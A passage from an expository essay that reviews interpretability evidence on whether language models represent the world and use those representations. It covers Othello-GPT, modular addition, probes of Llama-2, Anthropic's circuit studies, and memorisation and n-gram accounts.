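This answers most of Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too weak to work out the board from a list of moves. Whether a disc has changed colour depends on combinations of many moves, so the network must have done that part of the calculation. Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence and became more confident after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding.

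A high score can still mislead if the probe's task is easier than it looks. Many discs keep their original colour, so guessing each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring later changes, is often correct. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello-GPT's probes with this baseline. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below the baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

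The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's variables may not be the ones we expect. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white pieces, the seemingly obvious way to describe an Othello board, would have wrongly concluded that the network contained no simple record of the board.

The internal board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's move predictions were first correct. From about move 30, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. The network still used the board at this stage, since changing it altered the predictions as expected (0.112 errors, compared with 1.988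 without the change). Other researchers have argued that the network computes the board using many narrow rules. That would affect what kind of model the board is, but not whether the network uses it.

### Other models and other games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of more than 20 million random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of their moves were illegal.

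Yuan and Søgaard tested whether different models arrive at similar internal states, rather than training probes. They looked for a linear map that turns one model's final activations into another's, and measured how well the results matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% would be a perfect match. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker to me because they did not change the activations to see whether the models use what they share, and the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so what they shared was not yet an accurate board.

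The first evidence of this kind came from chess. According to Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained language models on lists of chess moves, and the models learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The predictions suggested that the models were tracking the board, but the researchers did not examine the form of any internal states. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) later did so for chess models, following the work on Othello-GPT. Chess is a harder test than Othello because it has six kinds of piece and the legality of some moves, such as castling, depends on earlier moves as well as the current position. Mitchell counts results on chess and simple mazes as similar evidence to the Othello findings.

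Each of these models learned a single set of rules. Ordinary text describes many situations with different rules, so it matters whether one network can represent several worlds without confusing them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato study multiple world models in *MetaOthello* (2026), again using Othello as a controlled setting.

### Addition on a circle

Othello-GPT's researchers found a state that the network uses, but they did not work out every step from the moves to the answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came much closer to a complete account of the network for modular addition. In their main experiment, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained this one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

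The network learned to treat addition as rotation. It turns each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. This places the number on a circle. With $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, the network then combines their sines and cosines using the rule

$$
\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta
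$$

and a similar one for the sine, which adds the two angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on

$$
\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)
$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would hardly be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five cosines are added with equal weight, that answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

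Three findings support this account. The numbers' initial activations consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. The researchers also found directions inside the network that closely matched $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, and these functions accounted for more than 90% of the variation along each direction. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

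Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten directions for the sines and cosines, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Few other experiments on neural networks test a proposed algorithm in this much detail.

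The researchers also used the five frequencies to follow the change from memorisation to the general method. At each point in training, they measured how well the network would do without those frequencies and how well it would do with only those. This revealed three phases:

1. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. Its loss on them fell whether or not the researchers removed the five frequencies, so it was not using them.
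2. Until about pass 9,400, its answers hardly changed. However, removing the frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples, so it was gradually switching from memory to the circle.
3. Between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network discarded the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new examples rose to almost 100%.

After 9,000 passes through its training data, the network had already built most of the general method, but someone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it had just memorised the data.

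Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, an extra training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circle method needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do. The predictive loss alone doesn't explain the switch, since memorisation had already brought the loss on the training examples close to zero. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity, the networks never learned the general method. When there were enough training examples, they learned to answer those examples and new ones at the same time. Both results matter for step 3 of the representational explanation, because they show that what training builds can depend on the amount of data and on pressures besides the prediction goal.

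Later researchers have found the circle in other networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how it develops in simple networks without attention. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work showed that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same sums.

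### From small worlds to ordinary text

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next token, learned an internal representation of the board that it uses. This refutes the claim that such training can teach a network nothing but surface statistics. The result does not show that large language models do the same. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) places Othello between modular addition, which is highly restricted, and natural language, where the subject matter is open-ended.

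One important difference from large language models is the amount of data per subject. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games, or about 1.2 billion moves, all on one small board with fixed rules. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, newly initialised models trained on 2 million random games still chose illegal moves between 8% and 16% of the time, and only the full set brought the rate below 0.1%. A large language model is trained on far more text in total, but that text covers most subjects much less thoroughly. The model may therefore represent common subjects well but rare ones badly or not at all.

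The board is also all anyone needs to know to predict the next random legal move. Li's essay calls it a "sufficient statistic" and contrasts it with real language models, where researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model. No comparable list of squares exists for a conversation about a divorce or a news report about an election. A researcher can still probe for particular features, but can't check whether the model has tracked everything relevant or calculate exactly which words should change after an intervention. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work even for a one-layer network with one task, and that larger models use many more mechanisms for much harder tasks.

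A network trained on a single task may also be more likely to use what it represents. Othello-GPT needed the board for almost every prediction, whereas a language model may form a map that few of its predictions require. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied this in models trained on ordinary text. They assigned fruits to the points of a small grid and gave the models a list of the fruits in the order that a random walk between neighbouring points would reach them. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of another, given a few pairs of fruits as examples of what "right" meant.

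A linear probe could predict from the activations which fruits were neighbours, so the models had formed something like a map of the grid. Solved examples with the fruits in different places made the models' answers more accurate and more dependent on the map, but did not make the map easier to read. Matsutani and colleagues tested this dependence by erasing the map from the activations and comparing the damage with that from erasing random directions. Erasing the map did relatively more damage when the models had been given solved examples.

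## Do large language models represent the world and use what they represent?

When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal board, they could use the rules of Othello to work out exactly which moves should become legal. Ordinary text has no equivalent set of rules, but researchers can ask the same two questions about large language models. Can a probe read a feature of the world from the activations? Does changing the activations to alter that feature change the output as expected? Researchers have much more evidence on the first question than on the second, partly because interventions are harder to design.

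### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave the base models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested them on places the probes had not been trained on.

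For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% within New York City, where many of the places are obscure. Other probes accounted for 84% of the variation in the death dates of historical figures and 89% in the release dates of songs, films and books. Non-linear probes did hardly any better, so the information is available in a linear form.

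However, a probe with thousands of weights might supply the geography itself. Suppose the model has one direction for places in France and another for places in Japan, but nothing about where either country is. The probe could learn from its training examples to output France's coordinates whenever the first direction is present. It would put every French town in the middle of France, which looks fairly accurate on a map of the world, but the information about where France is would be in the probe, not the model.

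To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. For each place, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This error is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for guessing. It averaged 0.07 when the training data included the country and 0.16 when they didn't. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right position relative to others, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geography is in the model, because the model might still have directions for regions that don't follow national borders. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error to 0.43, almost as bad as guessing. The results for time were much better, and leaving out a whole century hardly changed the error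 for historical figures.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that none of this directly shows that the model uses the map. They therefore looked for individual units whose weights matched the probes' directions, found some that tracked place or time, and performed what they call basic causal interventions on them. They regard the result as strong evidence of use, but it concerns single units rather than the whole map. A more direct test would move Paris to Rome's position on the internal map and check whether the model then outputs that Naples is closer to Paris than Brussels is. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model uses its map only to predict which places a text will mention together, like the imaginary model trained on sequences of town names.

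### Colours in a rotated space

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, had earlier tested whether a model's knowledge of colour words matches how colours relate to each other. They looked only at outputs, without decoding anything from the activations or intervening on them.

Computers store a colour as three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue, so pure red is (255, 0, 0). Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a prompt that paired some of these codes with names, for example the basic colours and several shades of red. The model then had to name the colour for a new code, such as the one for navy blue. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time.

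GPT-3 could have remembered these codes, since many web pages list them. The researchers therefore rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations between the colours. If the model had relied on remembered codes, its accuracy should have dropped, but it was 36%. When the researchers instead paired names and codes at random, accuracy fell to 13%. Lenient scoring, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", may explain why this score was not closer to zero. The results for compass directions on a small grid followed the same pattern, with 60% accuracy in the original version, 61% after rotation and 9% with random pairs.

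The largest GPT-2 model scored 19% on the original colours and 16% on the random pairs, so it showed little sign of using the relations between colours, but GPT-3 did use them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on colour and direction as evidence that models meet a structural condition on representation, which requires the relations between internal states to mirror those between the things they stand for. Patel and Pavlick's experiment supports this claim only indirectly, because it shows that the outputs reflect the structure of colour space but not which internal states, if any, have that structure.

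### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's circuit studies provide more direct evidence of use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the small networks in the model's layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses a long list of directions, which the researchers label.

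For a particular prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active direction raises or lowers the activity of later ones. This produces a graph of influences that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they check it by changing the same directions in the original model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph showed these steps:

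1. "Dallas" activated directions that the researchers had labelled "Texas".
2. "Capital" activated directions that made the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The two groups together raised the probability of "Austin".

The prompt did not contain the word "Texas", so the model supplied the intermediate step itself. To test whether the model used this step, the researchers replaced the activity of the "Texas" directions with that of "California" directions. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

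The result is hard to explain if the model only stored a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", because the intervention would then have left the answer unchanged or produced nonsense. Texts that give Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas must also be very rare. We would expect the new answer if the changed activations stood for the state and later layers looked up its capital. The experiment therefore meets Harding's requirement that an intervention change the output in line with the supposed content.

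Replacing the "Texas" direction with another state's also helps to justify its label, which the researchers chose after looking at examples. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the general problem of labeling with the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. A direction that responds to mentions of the bridge might stand for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, so researchers have to check that it responds strongly only to this bridge, as Templeton and colleagues did. The "Texas" direction could similarly stand for the American South or for cowboys, but if it did, replacing it with another state's direction would probably not make the model name that state's capital.

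The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that did not pass through "Texas", so the model was combining two-step reasoning with something closer to a stored association. The intervention shows that the two-step route can determine the answer. It does not show how much each route normally contributes, or whether the model handles less familiar facts the same way.

The same study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same directions when it gave the opposite of a word in English, French or Chinese, along with others specific to each language. The shared directions were more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. The overlap between languages is evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity, because the same internal state plays the same role in different settings. It also makes it less likely that the model relied on separate stored phrases in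 each language.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes before it began writing a rhyming line. They had expected something like improvisation, with the model writing one token at a time and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

In their example, the first line of a couplet ended with the words "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, directions for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. They then influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The model wrote a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit", which fitted the mention of a carrot in the first line.

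The researchers tested this by changing the plan at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected an unrelated word, it wrote a different line that led to that word. This shows that the model used the planned word while choosing the earlier ones. If the directions had affected only the final word, the model would have kept the rest of the original line and attached an ending that didn't fit.

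This result, like the experiments with hidden Markov models, shows that training on the next token can produce states that matter mainly for later tokens. But the feature represents a word the model has not yet written, so the result is evidence of planning, not of a representation of anything outside the text.

### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of space in a small Llama 3.2 model. They wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes predicted the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly.

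The researchers then tested whether the directions for these relations fit together as directions in physical space do. "Above" should be the opposite of "below", and the sum of "above" and "right" should point the same way as "diagonally above and to the right". Both were nearly true after the researchers reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best captured the relations. The sums differed from the diagonal relations by an average of 6 degrees in two dimensions, but by 67 degrees in the full activations (90 degrees would mean that the directions had nothing in common). The neat geometry is therefore only a small part of what the activations contain, and the researchers chose the dimensions in which it appears.

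To test whether the model uses what it represents, they added the direction for one relation to the activations at the last token of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 cases (74.3%). The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses its representation of space, but their test can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the direction they added only made a certain word more likely. They added it just before the model answered and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so a direction that represented the word "above" would have passed as easily as one that represented a position.

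A better test would check whether the model also changes what it infers from the new position. Suppose the prompt says a lamp is above a cup and the cup is above a table. If changing the activations moves the cup below the table, the model should become less certain that the lamp is above the table. The researchers ran no such test. They also did not study movement or whether the model keeps track of objects that the text stops mentioning.

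### Pulleys that lift nothing

Reasoning about a machine requires knowing where each part is and working out how the parts affect each other. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested this kind of reasoning in language models with pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person needs half the force but has to pull the rope twice as far.

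The researchers gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic the computer code for 810 diagrams and asked for the mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Their estimates still tended to rise with the true value, most clearly for GPT-4o. The thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling, which don't change the mechanical advantage, had no noticeable effect on the estimates.

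The number of pulleys had the strongest effect on the models' estimates. Systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but some of the pulleys in these diagrams only changed the rope's direction. Once Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other visible features, the true mechanical advantage was no longer associated with higher estimates from any model except GPT-4o. The models apparently picked out the relevant parts and then applied a heuristic, roughly that more pulleys give a greater mechanical advantage.

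In a second experiment, the models had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts in random places. They chose correctly 80.7% of the time, although their explanations were often wrong. One model's explanation was that the working system had more pulleys, but both systems had three. In a third experiment, the researchers connected the parts of the useless system so that it looked plausible, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. The two models they could still test were correct in 50.8% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. A model that understood a pair of diagrams should also have done equally well when the diagrams swapped sides, but neither model did.

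These results suggest that the models tracked the parts and roughly how they were arranged, but could not reliably work out what the arrangement would do. Robertson and Wolff did not examine activations, so they can't tell whether the models lacked a representation of how the parts were connected or failed to use one. The models may also have erred in turning the code into a picture, before considering any forces. The newest of the four models dates from November 2024, and current models may do better.

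### States that are ready to become words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples, because it uses the model's own vocabulary as the list of labels. Their "Jacobian lens" looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does so. It measures how small changes in the activations affect what the model eventually says, and averages this effect over many contexts. In simplified form, the effect of an activation $h_i$ on a word $w$ is

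$$
E_{i,w} = \text{average over contexts of } \frac{\partial\,\text{score}_w}{\partial h_i}
$$

where the fraction is the rate at which the word's score changes as the activation changes. (A Jacobian is a table of such rates.) If the activations at some point have large values where this effect is large for "spider", the lens lists "spider" as a concept the model is ready to mention.

The Jacobian lens also differs from a probe because it selects states by their effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these states the J-space. They report that a model can describe what is in the J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use it for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write down. Several later processes can also use the same content, much as the "Texas" state could contribute to an answer about a capital, a governor or a neighbouring state.

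They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that, according to a theory from neuroscience, makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss whether the comparison extends to consciousness. The representational explanation doesn't require the model to be conscious.

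Because the lens averages an activation's effects across contexts, it can miss states whose role depends heavily on context. If raising an activation makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model uses it every time. The lens also misses anything without a corresponding word, which may be a lot. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports the paper's view that most of the model's processing is automatic and takes place outside the J-space. The evidence of use therefore covers a special part of the network, and we can conclude much less from it about the rest.

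### Maps formed from a prompt

All the representations discussed so far came from training, but a model can also form one from its prompt, as with the fruits on a grid in Matsutani and colleagues' work. Park and colleagues (2025) had found that when a model reads a long enough random walk through such a grid, its activations for neighbouring fruits become more similar. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori and colleagues, 2026) showed that models often can't make much use of these representations.

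The researchers first tested whether open-weight models could use these representations to predict the next token. In a second task, the models had to answer a new kind of question using the structure they had just learned, such as which fruit is two steps away in a certain direction. The models struggled with both tasks, even when their activations contained the structure. The best commercial reasoning models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, were also unreliable on the second task. The open-weight results are the clearest case in ordinary language models of information that a probe can read but the model fails to use.

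Matsutani and colleagues replied in September 2026 by testing nine models from seven families, with up to 32 solved examples from other grids in the prompt. The examples made the models depend more on the map but did not make the map easier to read.

However, the solved examples moved the map into different directions in activation space. Probes trained on activations from prompts with solved examples could not read the map when the prompt had none, even though the final question was identical. The researchers suggest that later layers can read the map more easily in its new directions. In the middle and later layers, the model's attention also moved away from the instructions and towards the random walk, which contains the information about the grid.

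Matsutani and colleagues describe models' use of the map as partial, even when the models are given solved examples. Some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out some possible answers. Their comparison with erasing random directions also doesn't show the effect of erasing other task-relevant information. Solved examples helped models with Othello, visual puzzles and web tasks too, but the researchers did no interventions there, so those gains might have a different cause.

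The two studies are compatible. Lepori and colleagues show that a model can form a representation without using it, and Matsutani and colleagues show that changing the prompt can partly close this gap without changing the weights. Whether a model uses a representation may therefore depend on the prompt, so a single failed test doesn't show that the model can never use it.

### How much of a model's behaviour is covered?

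Researchers have decoded a wide range of features from large language models, including places, dates, spatial relations and, with the problems described earlier, the truth of statements. Convincing evidence that the models use these features is rarer. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California provided strong evidence, because the model's new answer depended on what the changed representation stood for. Changing the representations of spatial relations provided weaker evidence, because the changes may have affected only the model's choice of a word.

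Part of this difference arises because a good intervention takes much more work than a probe. Models may therefore use many decodable features without anyone having shown it. But we can't assume that they do, because the models in the work on grids contained information that would have helped them and still failed.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is the best available figure for how much circuit methods explain. They judged this themselves, on prompts they selected and a single model, so it doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what language models do. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their graphs also don't explain why the attention mechanism moves information from one token to another.

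Most of the successful cases also involve short answers. Naming a state's capital takes one or two tokens, while solving a hard mathematics problem may take many thousands. Anthropic's study included simple addition, but none of these experiments traces how a model solves a problem like those in FrontierMath. The experiments show that internal representations can determine a model's answer, but not that these representations account for its most impressive results.

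We also can't assume that the mechanism that produces one answer produces the others. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain mechanisms ranging from stored fragments of text and shallow heuristics to compact general methods, and that several can operate at once. For example, the question "capital of the state containing Dallas" activated both a two-step route and a shortcut. Researchers therefore have to test which mechanisms produce a particular answer, and for most answers nobody has done so yet.

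## Could stored text, word statistics or similarity to past examples do the work?

An explanation without representations of the world might therefore still be correct for most answers. The boldest such explanation is that a model stores its training text and retrieves its answers from it. More cautious critics say that it stores only statistics about which words appear together, or that it treats a new prompt as it learned to treat similar ones.

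### A machine that looks everything up

Block described Blockhead in 1981 as an objection to the Turing test, which tests whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. Blockhead would pass by searching a database. As Yetman notes, a look-up table can reproduce any finite function that another system computes with representations. Good answers alone therefore can't rule out that a model looked them up.

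A lookup table that stored a continuation for every prompt would need far more rows than training text could fill. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten choices for each token were sensible, $10^{20}$ prompts would remain. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If every position in that text supplied a different row, the table would still cover fewer than one in six million of these prompts.

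A look-up table also fails on any input it doesn't contain. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12. Language models can handle some new inputs. Othello-GPT made legal moves in games with an opening it had never seen, and GPT-3 named colours just as well after researchers rotated the colour space. Astra's proofs of open Erdős conjectures can't have been stored whole in a table.

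Models do recite some of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models recite more text verbatim when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Each doubling of model size, number of occurrences or prompt length adds roughly the same amount of recitation. A model is therefore more likely to recite a famous speech than an obscure blog post.

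### How much can a model store?

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a model has memorised something. A model that correctly writes out $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits, may have seen the number or may have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns in the data but not, ideally, this particular passage. For a passage $x$, the memorised amount in bits is

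$$
\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}
$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the whole passage. If the reference model gives the passage a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-20}$, the trained model has memorised 80 bits. If the reference model predicts the passage just as well, the formula gives zero, because general knowledge was enough.

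Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such data have no patterns, so a model can do better than guessing only by memorising. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average memorised per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

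If the same rate holds for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, it can memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. If storing the exact wording of a passage takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies, the model could store about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text. That is still tens of thousands of books, so a model can recite a great deal without storing anything close to a complete table. These figures are rough, because the rate was measured on models trained on random tokens, which had at most 20 million weights. The true limit may also be higher than the measured one, because training may not find the best way to store data.

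Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised the dataset as long as they could hold all of it. Once the data exceeded their capacity, memorisation fell and their predictions on new text began to improve. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages. These experiments suggest that the training text of today's models is far too large to store, so the predictive loss does push them towards general patterns.

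The patterns that replace memorised passages need not concern anything outside the text, however. They may be statistics about words.

### What is a stochastic parrot?

Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together word sequences from their training data according to how these combine. Yetman points out that this can describe either the task or the algorithm. As a description of the task, it is true and uncontroversial, because the model outputs tokens with probabilities that reflect the training text. It competes with the representational explanation only if it means that the model draws these tokens from a stored table of word combinations.

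In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue that a model's internal processes are entirely stochastic and driven only by correlations in data, without logical rules or an external world model. In an example they borrow from Shanahan, a model asked who first walked on the Moon outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation of such a sentence in its training data, not because it has retrieved the answer from a store of facts.

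A language model may do little more than repeat the most common continuation when it completes a sentence that appears on thousands of web pages. But most prompts have never been written before, so they have no most common continuation. The model must compute its probabilities for these prompts some other way, and calling the probabilities statistical doesn't explain how. A weather service also issues probabilities, for example, and it computes them by simulating the atmosphere.

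The word "stochastic" is also misleading. A network with fixed weights computes the same probabilities every time it gets the same prompt, and chance normally enters only when the program picks a token. Floridi and colleagues reply that the process is stochastic in effect even without random picks, since training starts from random weights and extracts frequencies and correlations. But that description fits the modular-addition network equally well, and that network learned to add angles on a circle. To decide between the two accounts, we need to know how well actual word statistics predict what a model does.

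### Matching a transformer with word counts

The classic statistical model of language is the n-gram model, which counts how often each run of $n$ tokens occurs in a body of text. The probability of token $t$ after a context $C$ is

$$
P(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{count}(C\,t)}{\text{count}(C)}
$$

If "the tired dog" occurs 40 times and "slept" follows it 10 times, "slept" gets a probability of 1/4. This counting method fails when the context never occurs in the data, as is usually the case for long contexts. The usual remedy, called backing off, is to drop the earliest tokens until the remaining context appears in the data.

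Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used a more flexible set of several hundred rules. Each rule applies to up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each token, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule matches "the", then any word, then "dog", and so combines the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For each prediction of a trained transformer, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both ranked the same token first.

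He tested a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. None of the test passages were in the models' training data.

| How often the transformer's top prediction matches … | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| the best-fitting n-gram rule | 79% | 68% |
| a single rule that backs off | 57% | 44% |
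| the token that actually came next | 70% | 55% |

Nguyen got the striking figures in the top row by picking the best-fitting rule after seeing the transformer's output. With enough rules, this guarantees success. A set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would match every top prediction and explain nothing. Nguyen raises this problem himself, so he also measured the distance between the rule's full list of probabilities and the transformer's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On TinyStories the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so rules that use more context do capture more of the transformer's behaviour. On Wikipedia it was still 0.39 with seven tokens.

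Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit next. A full n-gram account would need a procedure for choosing among hundreds of rules at every step, and that procedure might itself depend on what the text is about. Of the accounts in the table, only the single backoff rule predicts in advance what the transformer will do, and it gets the transformer's top prediction wrong in 43% of cases on TinyStories and 56% on Wikipedia.

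The results still show that word counts could produce much of a small model's output. A network may well also learn word statistics first. Nguyen found that the transformer's predictions approached those of simple rules early in training, then moved away from them and towards those of rules that use more context.

Some of the predictions that no rule matched may be near ties between two reasonable words, or may depend on a phrase more than seven tokens back, so they aren't by themselves evidence that the model represents the world. But an average over tokens can also hide the tokens that matter most. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem with a sentence of 20 tokens, 19 of which are routine phrasing and one of which is the answer. Word counts might predict 95% of the sentence without explaining why the answer is right.

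Larger models don't seem to have improved by following the rules more closely. When Nguyen compared Wikipedia models of three sizes, accuracy on the actual text rose from 50.0% for the smallest to 54.9% for the largest, while agreement with the best-fitting rule hardly changed. He thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules, because writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request requires some grasp of concepts. He speculates that an analogous account might work with categories of words instead of particular words, which would bring it closer to an explanation based on similarity to past examples.

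### Retrieval by resemblance

A table that also accepts near matches can handle inputs it doesn't contain. Kambhampati (2024) calls what language models do "approximate retrieval", and Saba (2024) compares them to fuzzy hash tables, which put inputs with shared features into the same bucket and give them similar outputs. Yetman gives the example of an English-to-French translator that compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters and has learned "cat" and "kitten" but not "kitty". "Kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten" and nothing with "cat", so the translator outputs *chaton* ("kitten"), a good translation of a word it has never seen.

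An account of this kind allows success on new inputs, so the evidence against look-up tables doesn't rule it out. But it predicts that an input resembling a past example should get a similar answer even when that answer is wrong. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the same translator would translate it as a word for a small cat.

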